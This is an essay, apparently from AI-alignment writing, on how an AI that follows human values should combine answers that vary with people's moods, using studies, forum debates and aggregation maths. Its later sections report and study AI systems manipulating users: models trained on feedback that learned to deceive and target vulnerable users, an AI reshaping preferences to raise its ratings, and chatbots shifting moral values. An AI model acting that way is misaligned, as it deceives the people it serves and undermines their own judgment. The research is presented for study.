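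After choosing a job, the students rated its good features more highly than before and its drawbacks as less serious. They did the opposite for the job they rejected. On a scale from −5 to +5, their ratings favoured the chosen job by an average of 0.41 before the decision and 0.95 just after it. A week later the average was 0.10, not significantly different from its level before the decision.

A second experiment with 82 students tested how quickly the change fades, using this choice and another one between two different jobs. Ratings were back near their starting level within 10 to 15 minutes for three of the four groups of choosers, but not for the group that chose the higher salary.

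Earlier experiments had found that such shifts mostly happen before people announce a decision, so they are not just justifications made afterwards. Simon and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to choose between two nearly equal options, and that temporarily exaggerating the difference lets them choose with confidence. The students' original ratings already leaned towards the job they chose, so the shifts strengthened their preferences rather than reversing them.

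There is reason to distrust the confidence people feel after reflecting, because if a mood tips a close decision one way, deciding may then make the considerations on that side seem weightier. Joan could finish thinking in November convinced that her mortgage hardly matters, and in February convinced that it matters more than almost anything. Someone who compared her views at those two moments would overestimate how far apart they usually are. Asking her again a week after each decision would be a better test, although her mood may not have lifted by then.

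Some of these changes may last. Simon and colleagues expect people to learn more from unfamiliar decisions, such as a first-time parent's choice of pushchair, and to keep reworking decisions they regret. The students in their study had no real job at stake and no reason to think about the offers again. A decision about how much to give after a brother's death is unfamiliar and hard to stop thinking about.

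Job hunters think about their decision for months, but their stated priorities still change a good deal. In *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) surveyed students from 11 American colleges in the autumn, in February and in May as they looked for work. Each time, the students listed up to ten features of their ideal job. On average, 26% of the different features on a student's first and last lists appeared on both. Two lists of five features that shared two would have about the same overlap.

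A low overlap is only weak evidence that preferences changed, since someone can forget to list a good salary and still want one. Job hunters also have good reason to revise their lists as they learn what employers offer. More surprisingly, students' ratings of how far their preferences had stayed the same were almost unrelated to the actual overlap between their first and last lists, with a correlation of 0.07. So if Joan says in June that she has always thought 10% was right, her confidence is poor evidence that she thought so in November.

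### Reflecting in more than one mood

None of these studies had the same people reflect separately in different moods and compared their conclusions, as the ideal study would.

The closest evidence comes from the two sessions at Cornell. The same students reconsidered their choices on two days, presumably in somewhat different moods, and more than a quarter of their reconsidered choices still differed between the sessions. Moods could have caused some of those differences, but so could changes in the sums of money, choices between nearly equal options, or remaining error. The main analysis did not account for how the students felt.

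The Cornell project may still hold data that could begin to fill the gap. Nearly all the returning students also took part in a separate experiment on happiness, which sent them six text messages a day for four weeks around the second session. During that session, just after making their first choices and before reconsidering them, each student had a coin flip to win a randomly assigned prize of $1, $5, $25 or $125. Some students therefore reconsidered their choices just after winning or missing out on $125.

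Benjamin and colleagues treated the happiness experiment as unrelated and did not compare these groups in their main results. Someone with the data could check whether winners and losers revised towards different choices, and whether either group moved further from the choices they had settled on weeks earlier. With 237 students, four prizes and a fair coin, only about 30 would have won $125 and about 30 would have missed it, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Winning money might also change how people feel about risk for reasons other than mood. The pleasure of an unexpected $125, like the effect of a film, is mild and brief compared with Joan's grief.

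## Whether it matters less whose values an AI follows

If one person's values vary a great deal, it might matter less which person's values an AI follows. Joan could reason like this:

1. If she reflected carefully in grief, in fear and in contentment, her three conclusions would differ from one another about as much as they would differ from a stranger's.
2. She would accept an AI that followed any of her three conclusions.
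3. What makes an AI acceptable to her is how close the values it follows are to her own.
4. So she should accept, or nearly accept, an AI that followed a stranger's values.

The studies in earlier sections address only the claim about how much Joan's conclusions would differ, and they support a weaker version of it. In the Dutch values survey and on the controversial kidney pairs, two random people differed more than one person did on two occasions, but at most about twice as much. Those comparisons used stated answers, and if reflection removed the effects of mood, Joan's conclusions would vary far less than the argument assumes.

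We can't learn what Joan is willing to accept by measuring how much her preferences vary. She puts up with her moods in ordinary life partly because they pass. An AI that acted permanently on her February answer would commit her to it long after her fear had passed. People already guard against their own moods, for example by sleeping on a big decision, so Joan might well refuse in June to let an AI follow the answer she gave when she was frightened.

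Even if the argument works for Joan, it may not work for her neighbours. In the invented town, Joan's answers run from 1% to 25% of income, Martin's from 4% to 12%, and Ruth's from 13% to 20%. If Joan would accept any figure within her own range, she would accept any of Martin's or Ruth's. But Ruth's lowest figure is above Martin's highest, so neither has the same reason to accept the other's answers. The argument gives changeable people a reason to accept the values of steady people, but not the reverse.

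Matching on each question separately isn't enough either. Martin might agree with the grieving Joan about charity and with the frightened Joan about prisons, a combination that Joan doesn't hold in any mood.

### A person as a coalition

Two commenters on the forum LessWrong, wedrifid and TheOtherDave, argued about whether a person has a single set of values. Defending the worry that some people are "jerks", wedrifid argued that if an AI followed the combined wishes of wedrifid and ten people with irreconcilably different values, wedrifid might find the result abhorrent. An AI that followed wedrifid's extrapolated volition alone would still give the other ten some weight, but only as much as wedrifid wanted.

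TheOtherDave accepted this for anyone with a single set of values but doubted that humans have one. If Dave is a group of parts that want different things, each part should want the AI to ignore most of Dave, just as Dave might want it to ignore most of humanity. One part's values might even have more support in humanity as a whole than within Dave.

In the invented town, for example, Joan says 10% when she is contented. Only one of her own three answers is within three points of that, but four of the town's nine are: her 10%, Martin's 8% and 12%, and Ruth's 13%. When contented, she would therefore be more likely to get an answer she liked by picking at random from the town's nine answers than from her own three.

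wedrifid replied that a person has already decided, at least implicitly, which of their parts to endorse. wedrifid's amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, might resemble another person's amygdala more than it resembles wedrifid's ideals. That would be no reason to let the other person's amygdala influence the AI. On this view, what matters is whether a person endorses a value, not how closely it resembles their other values, so Joan was wrong to judge an AI by closeness alone.

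TheOtherDave replied that Dave's endorsements also change, because different coalitions of parts take charge at different times. The coalitions usually keep one another's promises, since each wants later ones to honour its own. But they might stop cooperating if one part had a chance to impose its values on the whole world. TheOtherDave concluded that nobody can exclude the jerks and still include a whole person, because anything simple enough to be free of bad values would be too simple to count as a human being.

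wedrifid's reply works well for Fred's hatred, which he disowns, but less well for Joan's grief, which she endorses only some of the time. There is some evidence of a stable core, because most of the values that Australians ranked highest also seemed to be their steadiest, and TheOtherDave allowed that people endorse some things fairly consistently.

TheOtherDave's conclusion is too strong, though. Joan may not know whether her extrapolated volition should include what she felt in grief, but she can be sure it shouldn't include a passing wish to humiliate a colleague. And even if everyone has some cruel parts, some people may have far more than others.

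### A dictator's extrapolated wishes

If it hardly matters whose values an AI follows, even a dictator's should be tolerable. Habryka (2026) defends something close to this in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. Habryka doesn't assume that all minds reach the same values when they reflect, and allows that even humans might diverge radically.

The main argument is that dictators do many terrible things to stay in power. They buy off allies, crush rivals and rig elections, and a ruler who no longer feared a coup might not want to do any of this. Habryka also thinks that the struggle for power selects mostly for competence, and that people exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. Dictators have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's.

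Habryka takes seriously the possibility that a dictator would torture enemies forever. But Habryka argues that this would outweigh the good in a vast, flourishing civilisation only if the dictator kept creating new victims, and that hatred of particular people wouldn't normally lead to that. Habryka also doubts that an advanced civilisation would cause much suffering as a by-product. The most efficient way to produce meat, for example, would involve growing muscle and fat without an animal that can feel.

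In the comments, Thane Ruthenis gave the strongest statement of the opposing view, arguing that many people enjoy having power over others, or having some group they are allowed to treat cruelly. A world built to suit them might include victims on purpose, so greater efficiency wouldn't remove the suffering. Ruthenis considered Putin controlling a human-level AI worse than human extinction.

Another commenter objected that Habryka's reasoning is one-sided. Habryka argues that if a dictator wanted people only for their admiration, the ideal admirers would be too simple to suffer. By the same reasoning, a dictator who wanted happy subjects might end up with subjects too simple to enjoy much. Habryka needs a reason to think that dictators care more deeply about other people's happiness than about their submission. His remark that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren may provide one,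 since parents usually care how their children's lives actually go.

Some commenters doubted that a dictator would reflect at all. Habryka replied that a capable ruler with centuries to live would want to become more intelligent, and that staying the same for so long would take deliberate effort. However, a ruler could become far more intelligent without questioning their values, and might use the new abilities to make those values permanent.

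*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply posted in May 2026, argues that the outcome could depend on the order in which a person changes. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge of economics and society, he might realise that he had blamed Jews for things they hadn't caused. But if he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before he learned anything that could weaken it. This is Marcello's worry about the order of arguments, with far higher stakes. If the reply is right, the method of extrapolation could matter as much as whose values are extrapolated.

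The post's guess is that 5–50% of people would want others' suffering for its own sake, even if they had godlike powers and nothing to fear. One commenter put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at about 1%, or 10% among those likely to gain such power. Another thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale after reflecting. None of these guesses is based on data, and studies of ordinary people choosing between kidney patients can't show which is closest.

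Even if Habryka is right, it would still matter whose values an AI follows. Habryka compares a dictator's extrapolated wishes with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, and would still prefer an AI that followed Habryka's own wishes. A future can be much better than an empty universe and still be much worse than the one Joan would choose.

### Trusting strangers more or oneself less

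Joan could also reason in the opposite direction. If she would refuse an AI that followed a stranger's values, and her own conclusions in other moods would differ from her present ones about as much as the stranger's do, she should also refuse an AI that followed her conclusions from those moods.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes where this reasoning leads, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. On this view, an AI whose goals leave out one thing people care about could create a worthless future. For example, an AI that ignored boredom might have people repeat a single perfect experience forever.

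The danger comes from pursuing a goal to extremes, because two sets of values can support the same familiar choices but conflict over options that only a very powerful AI could create. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians mainly want less suffering. Both might fund the same hospital, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

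Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience repeated forever, so their ideal future might be worthless to Yudkowsky. Anyone who accepts the reasoning should distrust everybody whose values differ slightly from their own, including their own later self, since a book, a love affair or even indigestion might change their values a little. Only "this precise person-moment" would be fit to take control, and that moment would pass before the person could act. Carlsmith doesn't defend this view and says Yudkowsky doesn't hold it, but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards it and are open to question.

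Whether evidence of variation should lead Joan to trust strangers more or herself less depends on how much difference in values she can tolerate. Suppose her values in another mood are a distance of 1 from her present values, and a typical stranger's are a distance of 1.5. If a future guided by values up to 5 away would still be good by her present standards, she can trust both. If it would be worthless beyond 0.1, she can trust neither. If the limit is 1.2, she can trust herself but not the stranger, so the choice of person matters a great deal even though the two distances are similar.

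The limit probably depends on how much power the AI has and whether anyone can reverse what it does. Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining any single agent with complete control. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals limit what each can do. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough, because good values also need some power behind them.

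One safeguard against an untrustworthy later self is to make changes provisional. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggested trying a change to one's mind for a while, then returning to the earlier state and deciding whether to keep it. Another replied that thousands of small changes, each acceptable when it was made, could still turn a kind person into a cruel one. It is also unclear which of Joan's selves should decide. If the contented Joan could veto whatever she learned in grief, the safeguard would favour contentment, much as Rawls's preference for calm does.

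Some people expect reflection to make people's values more alike, and conclude that it matters less whose values an AI follows. Soares says in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) that if AI researchers do their job properly, it "shouldn't matter who does the job". He guesses that an AI following his own extrapolated volition would act almost exactly like one following humanity's, perhaps because his extrapolated self would choose to follow humanity's. A commenter objected that reflection has many possible end points, and that whoever picks the reflection procedure influences the result.

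The research organisation Forethought suggests in *Convergence and Compromise* that if most people with power came to understand what is truly good and wanted to pursue it, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. But according to a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, if ethics has no facts independent of people's attitudes, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to reach the same conclusions.

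The hope for convergence conflicts with Joan's argument, although both lead to the same conclusion. Joan reasons that a stranger's values are acceptable because her own conclusions vary so much, whereas the hope depends on careful thought removing most of that variation. Any evidence that Joan would reach different conclusions in different moods, even after long reflection, would support her premise and count against convergence.

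### What similar values leave out

Many of the things Joan wants concern particular people. In every mood, she wants her mother to be well and her house to be safe, while Martin wants the same for his family. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of Bob and Sally, who each want good things only for themselves. Their values have the same form, but an AI that served Bob would do nothing for Sally.

Suppose two neighbours, Joan and Martin, each have to say how much of a $1,000 prize should go to Joan. Joan might say $900 when contented, $700 when grieving and $1,000 when frightened, while Martin says $50, $100 and $0 in the same moods. Joan's answers differ by up to $300, but her lowest is still $600 above Martin's highest. Value surveys can miss this difference between them. If Joan and Martin both rate a comfortable life as very important, they get the same score, even if each is thinking only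 of their own comfort.

A commenter defending Soares argued that such wishes needn't conflict, because most concern a person's own life and a universe with abundant resources has room to satisfy everyone separately. That is a good reply if the AI takes everyone into account, but it doesn't help Martin if the AI listens only to Joan. Joan might become more generous once her own family had everything it needed, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient hypothesis that needs evidence.

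The argument also compares Joan with a typical stranger, but the person who ends up directing an AI may be far from typical. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that human values may not vary much overall, since most people like friendship, love and games, but that the people willing to seize power for themselves probably come from the worst end of the range. It allows that they might behave better once they were secure and had plenty of everything.

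Suppose that kindness follows a bell curve, and that lasting differences between people and one person's changes from moment to moment both have a standard deviation of 1. Joan's kindness at two random moments would then differ by about 1.1 on average, and the kindness of two random people, each at a random moment, by about 1.6. But the cruellest one in a million people would average at least 4.75 below the mean, more than four times the typical difference between two of Joan's moments. If Joan is average, she would be that cruel about one moment in a million.

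Even a few such people could make choosing someone at random a bad bet. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a similar point about bargaining. In the note's example, 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99% would create Heaven, choosing one person at random to decide has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than having no future.

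Fairness would still matter even if there were no extreme people and Joan and Martin reached identical conclusions. Martin could reasonably object if the AI consulted only Joan, just as people expect a vote even when they know their neighbours will vote the same way. Arbital describes extrapolating only one's friends' volitions as being a jerk to everyone else. It adds that Alice has no good way to persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's extrapolated volition rather than Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own, so extrapolating everyone's is the natural point of agreement. If the outcome also depends on each person's mood when they start to reflect, Carol has even less reason to favour Alice.

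If Joan's argument were sound, it would also weaken the case for leaving anyone out. Someone who would accept a stranger's values almost as readily as her own loses little when the AI counts both. Habryka expects most people's extrapolated wishes to turn out well but still wants broad representation, partly because giving control of the future to whoever builds the AI first would encourage a dangerous race.

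## Combining the answers of people who disagree with themselves

An AI that gives everyone a say has to combine many people's answers into one decision, but each answer depends partly on when the person gave it. The AI therefore has to estimate each person's view before combining everyone's views.

### Estimating a person's average from a few answers

Suppose an AI asks Joan once what share of her income she ought to give, and she says 25%. It knows the average answer in her town is 12%, but it doesn't know that she has just buried her brother. An answer that far above average probably reflects both a lasting difference between Joan and her neighbours and her circumstances that week. The best guess at her own average answer over time is therefore between 12% and 25%.

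Let *r* be the intraclass correlation and *m* the number of answers Joan has given at unrelated, randomly chosen moments. The best linear guess is

guess = group mean + *w* × (mean of her answers − group mean), where *w* = *mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The fraction *w* is the share of the variance in such averages that comes from lasting differences between people.

If *r* is 0.5, one answer gives a *w* of 0.5 and a guess of 18.5% for Joan. If she had averaged 25% over four answers, *w* would be 0.8 and the guess 22.4%. In the invented town *r* is only 0.21, so a single answer of 25% gives a guess of 14.8%, fairly close to her real average of 12%.

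Knowing a person's mood improves the guess. Martin says 12% when grieving, which is typical for the town overall but 7 points below the town's grieving average of 19%. With the common mood effect removed, *w* for one answer is 0.51, and the guess for Martin falls from 12% to about 8.5%, close to his real average of 8%.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It gives the smallest average squared error of any linear guess, but it can treat minorities badly. If one resident in twenty belonged to a church whose members give 30% in every mood, then with an *r* of 0.5 and one answer each, the AI would estimate 21% for each of them. Those estimates would all be too low, whereas the errors for the rest of the town would mostly cancel out.

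Asking more questions reduces the problem, since four answers would raise the guess to 26.4%. The AI could also shrink steady people's answers less. If someone's answers vary only a quarter as much as the average person's, a single answer should get a *w* of 0.8 instead of 0.5, though the AI would need several answers to discover that the person is steady. Shrinking towards the church's average instead of the town's would help most members, but the AI would misjudge a member who had quietly stopped giving.

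Shrinkage also changes how much people appear to disagree. With an *r* of 0.5, single answers have twice the variance of people's real averages, and the shrunken guesses based on them have half. The town's average is the same either way, so a town that only averages everyone's figures can ignore the issue. But if the town lets residents veto whatever they find intolerable, shrinkage could erase the objections the veto is meant to protect. An AI should count an objection as the person made it, even if it uses shrinkage to predict what the person will want next month.

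### How to spend a limited number of questions

A developer who can ask 1,000 questions could ask 1,000 people once or 250 people four times. Asking 1,000 people gives a more precise estimate of the group's average, because four answers from one person share that person's lasting peculiarities. Repeated asking multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's answers. With four answers each and an *r* of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so asking 250 people four times is only as precise as asking 400 people once.

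To serve individuals, the AI needs to estimate each person's own average. With the same *r*, a person's first answer removes half of the initial uncertainty about that average, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. If the AI serves only those 250 people, it should ask each of them four times, which leaves a fifth of the initial uncertainty. If it serves all 1,000, it should ask everyone once before asking anyone twice. Either way, the developer has to repeat some questions to estimate *r*.

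These calculations assume that people's moods are unrelated, and an event that affects the whole town breaks that assumption. If the town's largest employer closed and differences between dates accounted for 5% of the variance in answers, asking 1,000 people on one day would give only about as much information as 20 unrelated answers, and asking 10,000 would give hardly any more. Asking 100 people on each of ten dates would give as much as about 170. The dates must also be far enough apart for the effect to fade, or the answers on all ten would reflect the same shock.

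### Whether to combine moods or people first

Suppose the three neighbours vote on a tax for famine relief, and the AI knows how each would vote in each mood.

| | Contented | Grieving | Frightened | Majority of the person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Martin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | No | No | No | No |

Suppose three people each consider a tax at three different moments. Two of them support it at two of their three moments, and the third always opposes it. If an AI takes each person's majority answer and then counts people, the tax passes by two to one, but if it pools all nine answers, the tax fails by five to four. In the same way, a party can win most electoral districts with a minority of the votes. With many people and many moods, support in just over a quarter of all moments could be enough to win under the first method.

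The AI could also hold a vote in each mood and adopt whatever wins in most of them. The tax would win the vote held when the neighbours are contented and lose the other two, so it would fail. But if Martin said no when frightened instead of when grieving, the tax would win two of the three votes and pass, although nobody would support it in more moods than before.

The same problem arises with numerical answers. In the invented town, the neighbours' median figures for giving are 10%, 8% and 15%. The median of those three is 10%, but the median of all nine answers is 12%. Averaging gives 12% whether we average each person's answers first or pool them all, as long as everyone gives the same number of answers.

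Counting people first reduces the effect of slips. If Joan supports the tax but gives the wrong answer by mistake one time in five, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. Counting people first also treats her as someone who has to live with one decision throughout her changing moods.

Pooling gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Ruth contributes three votes against the tax, while Joan's yes votes outnumber her no votes by only one. That seems fair if Joan wavers because she barely cares. In the kidney studies, people wavered most over patients they valued almost equally. It seems less fair if Joan is torn between two things that both matter a great deal to her. Someone can also answer consistently because they have never thought about the question.

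Counting every moment equally would give more votes to people who live longer. A better version of pooling gives each person one vote and lets them split it. Joan and Martin would each cast two-thirds of a vote for the tax, which would still fail by one and two-thirds votes to one and a third. This treats people equally while still counting their changes of mind. Splitting votes seems the better default when people's views sincerely differ between moods. When the differences are mostly slips, it is better to find each person's majority view first and then count those views.

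### Giving weight to past and future selves

Splitting Joan's vote among her selves leaves open how much of it each should control. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group and asks how to combine their values. In one example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values making her own decisions too much to enjoy police work, but she expects police training to make her value conformity more.

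Pettigrew rejects letting any one self decide. In Pettigrew's example, if Aneri's current self always decided, she could change her values only when the change served the values she already had. Pettigrew also considers combining the selves' rankings inadequate, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a self prefers one option to another. Pettigrew instead proposes taking a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome, then choosing the option with the highest expected value.

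Suppose Aneri would value conservation work at 6 throughout her life. She values police work at 3 now and would value it at 7 after training. If her current and future selves get equal weight, police work averages 5, so she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her current self gets less than a quarter of the weight.

Pettigrew uses only the person's current beliefs in this calculation. Beliefs are meant to be true, so a future self can't complain if Aneri relies on the best evidence she has now, though it could complain if she ignored its values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew explains that future selves deserve weight because they live with the decision, and that past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices that benefit the current self. This leaves a good deal of freedom in setting the exact weights.

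The method can also give different results depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a prospective parent's values will shift over ten years as evidence emerges about whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert. With equal weights, if the calculation ignores the child's personality, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it distinguishes introvert from extrovert, adopting scores 0. The finer calculation gives full weight to a self's horror at an outcome that self thought unlikely. Pettigrew responds by using the most detailed description that matters to the person.

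A weighted average also requires a common scale for the preferences of different selves. The risks Joan would take to satisfy her preferences can measure their strength within a mood, but the numbers at the ends of that scale are arbitrary. Suppose the contented Joan prefers giving 10% to giving 25% by one unit, and the grieving Joan prefers 25% to 10% by one unit. Doubling the numbers on the grieving Joan's scale would change the weighted average, even though Joan's preferences in each mood would be the same.

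Pettigrew considers three standard ways to match the scales:

- Joan could imagine being each self and judge which of them would be better off. The book's objection is that people can't always empathise with a very different future self, and the hot-cold empathy gap suggests that moods raise the same problem.
- The AI could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But someone who imagined a new and more horrible torture would then appear to value lemon ice cream more, because everything else would move up the scale. Fear, which brings new disasters to mind, could have the same effect on Joan.
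- The AI could look for two outcomes that both selves value equally. Aneri's training shouldn't affect how much she likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet, but a fully described outcome also includes how much conformity her job demands, and her selves disagree about that.

Pettigrew prefers a related method that matches intervals on the two scales. Any such matching is harder across moods than in Aneri's case, because a low mood can reduce the appeal of almost everything, including ice cream.

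Bykvist raises a deeper problem with using changing preferences to judge which life is better for someone. Suppose that if a woman led life A, she would feel neutral about it, rating it 0, and would rate life B at −2. If she led life B, she would rate it 6 and life A 8. She would prefer A whichever life she led, so A seems better for her. But she would be glad of B while living it and only neutral about A while living it, so B is good for her and A is not. These conclusions conflict, because a life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is.

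Bykvist resolves the contradiction by giving up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. He instead judges a life by how the person feels about it while leading it, and his *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) draws the same lesson. Learning how one's preferences will change resolves only some of these cases. Someone who wants to marry only if they will still want to be married can drop the wish if they learn that they won't. But someone who wants to be honest usually wants to remain honest even if they later stop caring about it.

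Bykvist's standard would be risky as a powerful AI's only rule. If a life is good for Joan whenever she favours it while living it, an AI could meet the standard by turning her into someone who is easily satisfied.

### Following whichever part of a person wins

Most plans for aligning AI with a person treat the person as having one set of wants. *The self-unalignment problem*, by Jan Kulveit and a co-author, instead models a person as several parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, plus a process that turns the parts' wishes into actions. What the person "wants" could then mean either what the process produces or what the parts want, and an AI needs some way to handle differences between the two.

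An AI might follow whichever part of a person wins at the time. Kulveit and a co-author object that this neglects the parts that lose and gives a capable AI a reason to interfere with the process that decides which part wins. In their example, someone asks an AI for help to be more productive at work, and the AI could comply by making the person stop caring about friends, family, sport and art. If an AI followed Joan's February answer, the easiest way to satisfy her might be to keep her frightened.

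Serving a person's parts directly can be just as bad. In another example, someone asks an AI to choose a holiday for a couple. The AI simulates years of the person's inner debate and concludes that they secretly want to leave their partner, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The AI has acted on a conclusion the person never reached, and has overruled the process by which they hold their life together.

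Bargaining between the parts would need rules, and the rules would favour some parts over others. Kulveit and the co-author discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch, which shows that an efficient policy for several parties must increasingly favour the one whose beliefs best predict what happens. A part of Joan that cared about strangers but was bad at forecasting would gradually lose influence, which they call somewhat cruel. Asking people how they want their conflicts resolved may not help either, since a person could have many stable combinations of wants and wants about those wants.

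The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2010 that an AI should work mostly with people's present goals. According to the summary of *Coherent Aggregated Volition* by pedrochaves, radical_negative_one and Kaj_Sotala, Goertzel doubted, like Marcello, that an inconsistent person has a single extrapolation. The AI would look for one consistent, compact set of goals and beliefs, as close as possible to everyone's and well supported by evidence. People would still resolve their own inconsistencies. In Goertzel's experiments with a reasoning program, repairing inconsistent beliefs step by step could end far from the original beliefs. Staying close to present goals avoids that danger, but Goertzel accepts that it preserves more of people's worse impulses.

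### When the AI changes the answers

Joan's moods would change without an AI, but an AI that talks to her every day can also influence what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which the AI's actions affect both the world and the preferences the person uses to judge that world.

In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each given at the time of the exposure, would lose 100 points on the first step, break even after the second and gain from the third onwards. It would therefore convert him, although the original Bob would never have wanted this.

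Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier self, so it permits manipulation |
| The person's at the start | Prevents legitimate changes of mind and can make later selves miserable |
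| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring all later effects | Still permits quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct, as in CEV | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could have, each of which must judge the result at least as good as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

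The last rule gives each of Joan's moods something like a veto. Suppose that doing nothing means giving nothing, and that in each mood she likes a gift less the further it is from her favourite figure. When Joan is frightened, her favourite is 1%, so she prefers giving nothing to giving more than 2%. The AI could therefore give at most 2%, however strongly she felt in other moods. Ruth's favourites are 13%, 15% and 20%, so the rule would let the AI choose anything from 13% to 20%. The rule protects people well when their moods roughly agree, but it leaves the AI able to do very little when they don't.

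Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise this rule as too cautious and argue that an AI can't avoid influencing people. They would instead require that the AI not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values beyond some tolerance, and that the person be able to endorse the result afterwards. The AI's effect on Bob would meet the second requirement, but so would successful brainwashing. Kanwal and Tran therefore add safeguards against manipulation and distorted beliefs, but someone still has to decide how much influence is too much.

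Training can produce manipulation even if nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average across users would have hidden most of the harm.

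Recent experiments with real people suggest that even neutral conversations have some effect. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had a conversation then gave personal interests more priority over social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared.

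If half of all answers came just after such a conversation, the variance from a shift of that size would be only about 3–7% of the variance within each group. But the shift moved people in a common direction, so interviewing more of them would not cancel it out. Spreading the interviews over several dates would not help either if the AI had the same effect every time. A developer who uses chatbots to learn people's values should therefore also ask some people the same questions without a chatbot.

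The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average of the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 with low ratings, the average had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

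The size of the effect is hard to judge from this design because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway. If ratings of these acts were as stable as ratings of moral dilemmas a week apart, with a correlation of 0.66, this movement alone would lower 7.5 to about 6.8. The acts discussed with the neutral chatbot had an average rating near the midpoint, so the stability of that average doesn't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report further checks that exclude this explanation, which also would not easily account for the whole rise among the lower ratings. A better design would randomly assign the direction in which the chatbot argues.

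Influence can also affect whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed 981 people who had short daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Those who talked about personal matters became more willing to discuss them with an AI and less willing to discuss them with a human. In separate experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose an AI later, even if they had originally asked for a human. An AI that followed people's latest choices would treat this change as evidence of what they wanted, even though the AI had helped cause it.

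There is less evidence of lasting harm to people's values in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found users who regretted sending personal messages drafted by an AI, some of whom complained that "it wasn't me". It found no confirmed case of someone acting on a value judgment that the AI had distorted, but the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

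### Choosing which mood governs

An AI that has Joan's three answers could follow the latest one, their average, or the one she gave when calm, or it could ask her which mood's answer to use.

Joan's latest answer is the right guide if she has changed her mind for good. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI tied strongly to a user's past preferences will fit that user less and less as circumstances change. But most changes in the long-running American attitude surveys didn't last. Following the latest answer also gives power to whoever chooses when to ask. An employer who wanted Joan to give less to charity could have the AI ask her right after a layoff announcement.

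An average is harder to manipulate in that way and better at removing slips. It works well for amounts that Joan can adjust, such as a monthly gift. It works badly when there is no middle option, as with adopting a child, and it can be slow to reflect a real change. Keswani and colleagues point out that some training methods give recent choices more weight while others are designed to resist random errors. The first kind suits someone whose values are developing, and the second suits someone who answers carelessly. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons as well as choices to tell these people apart.

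The answer a person gives when calm is best where the main danger is a mistake about facts or consequences, but it can't determine how much weight grief deserves. With a waiting period, the AI avoids acting on a mood before it has had time to pass, without assuming in advance that the mood was wrong.

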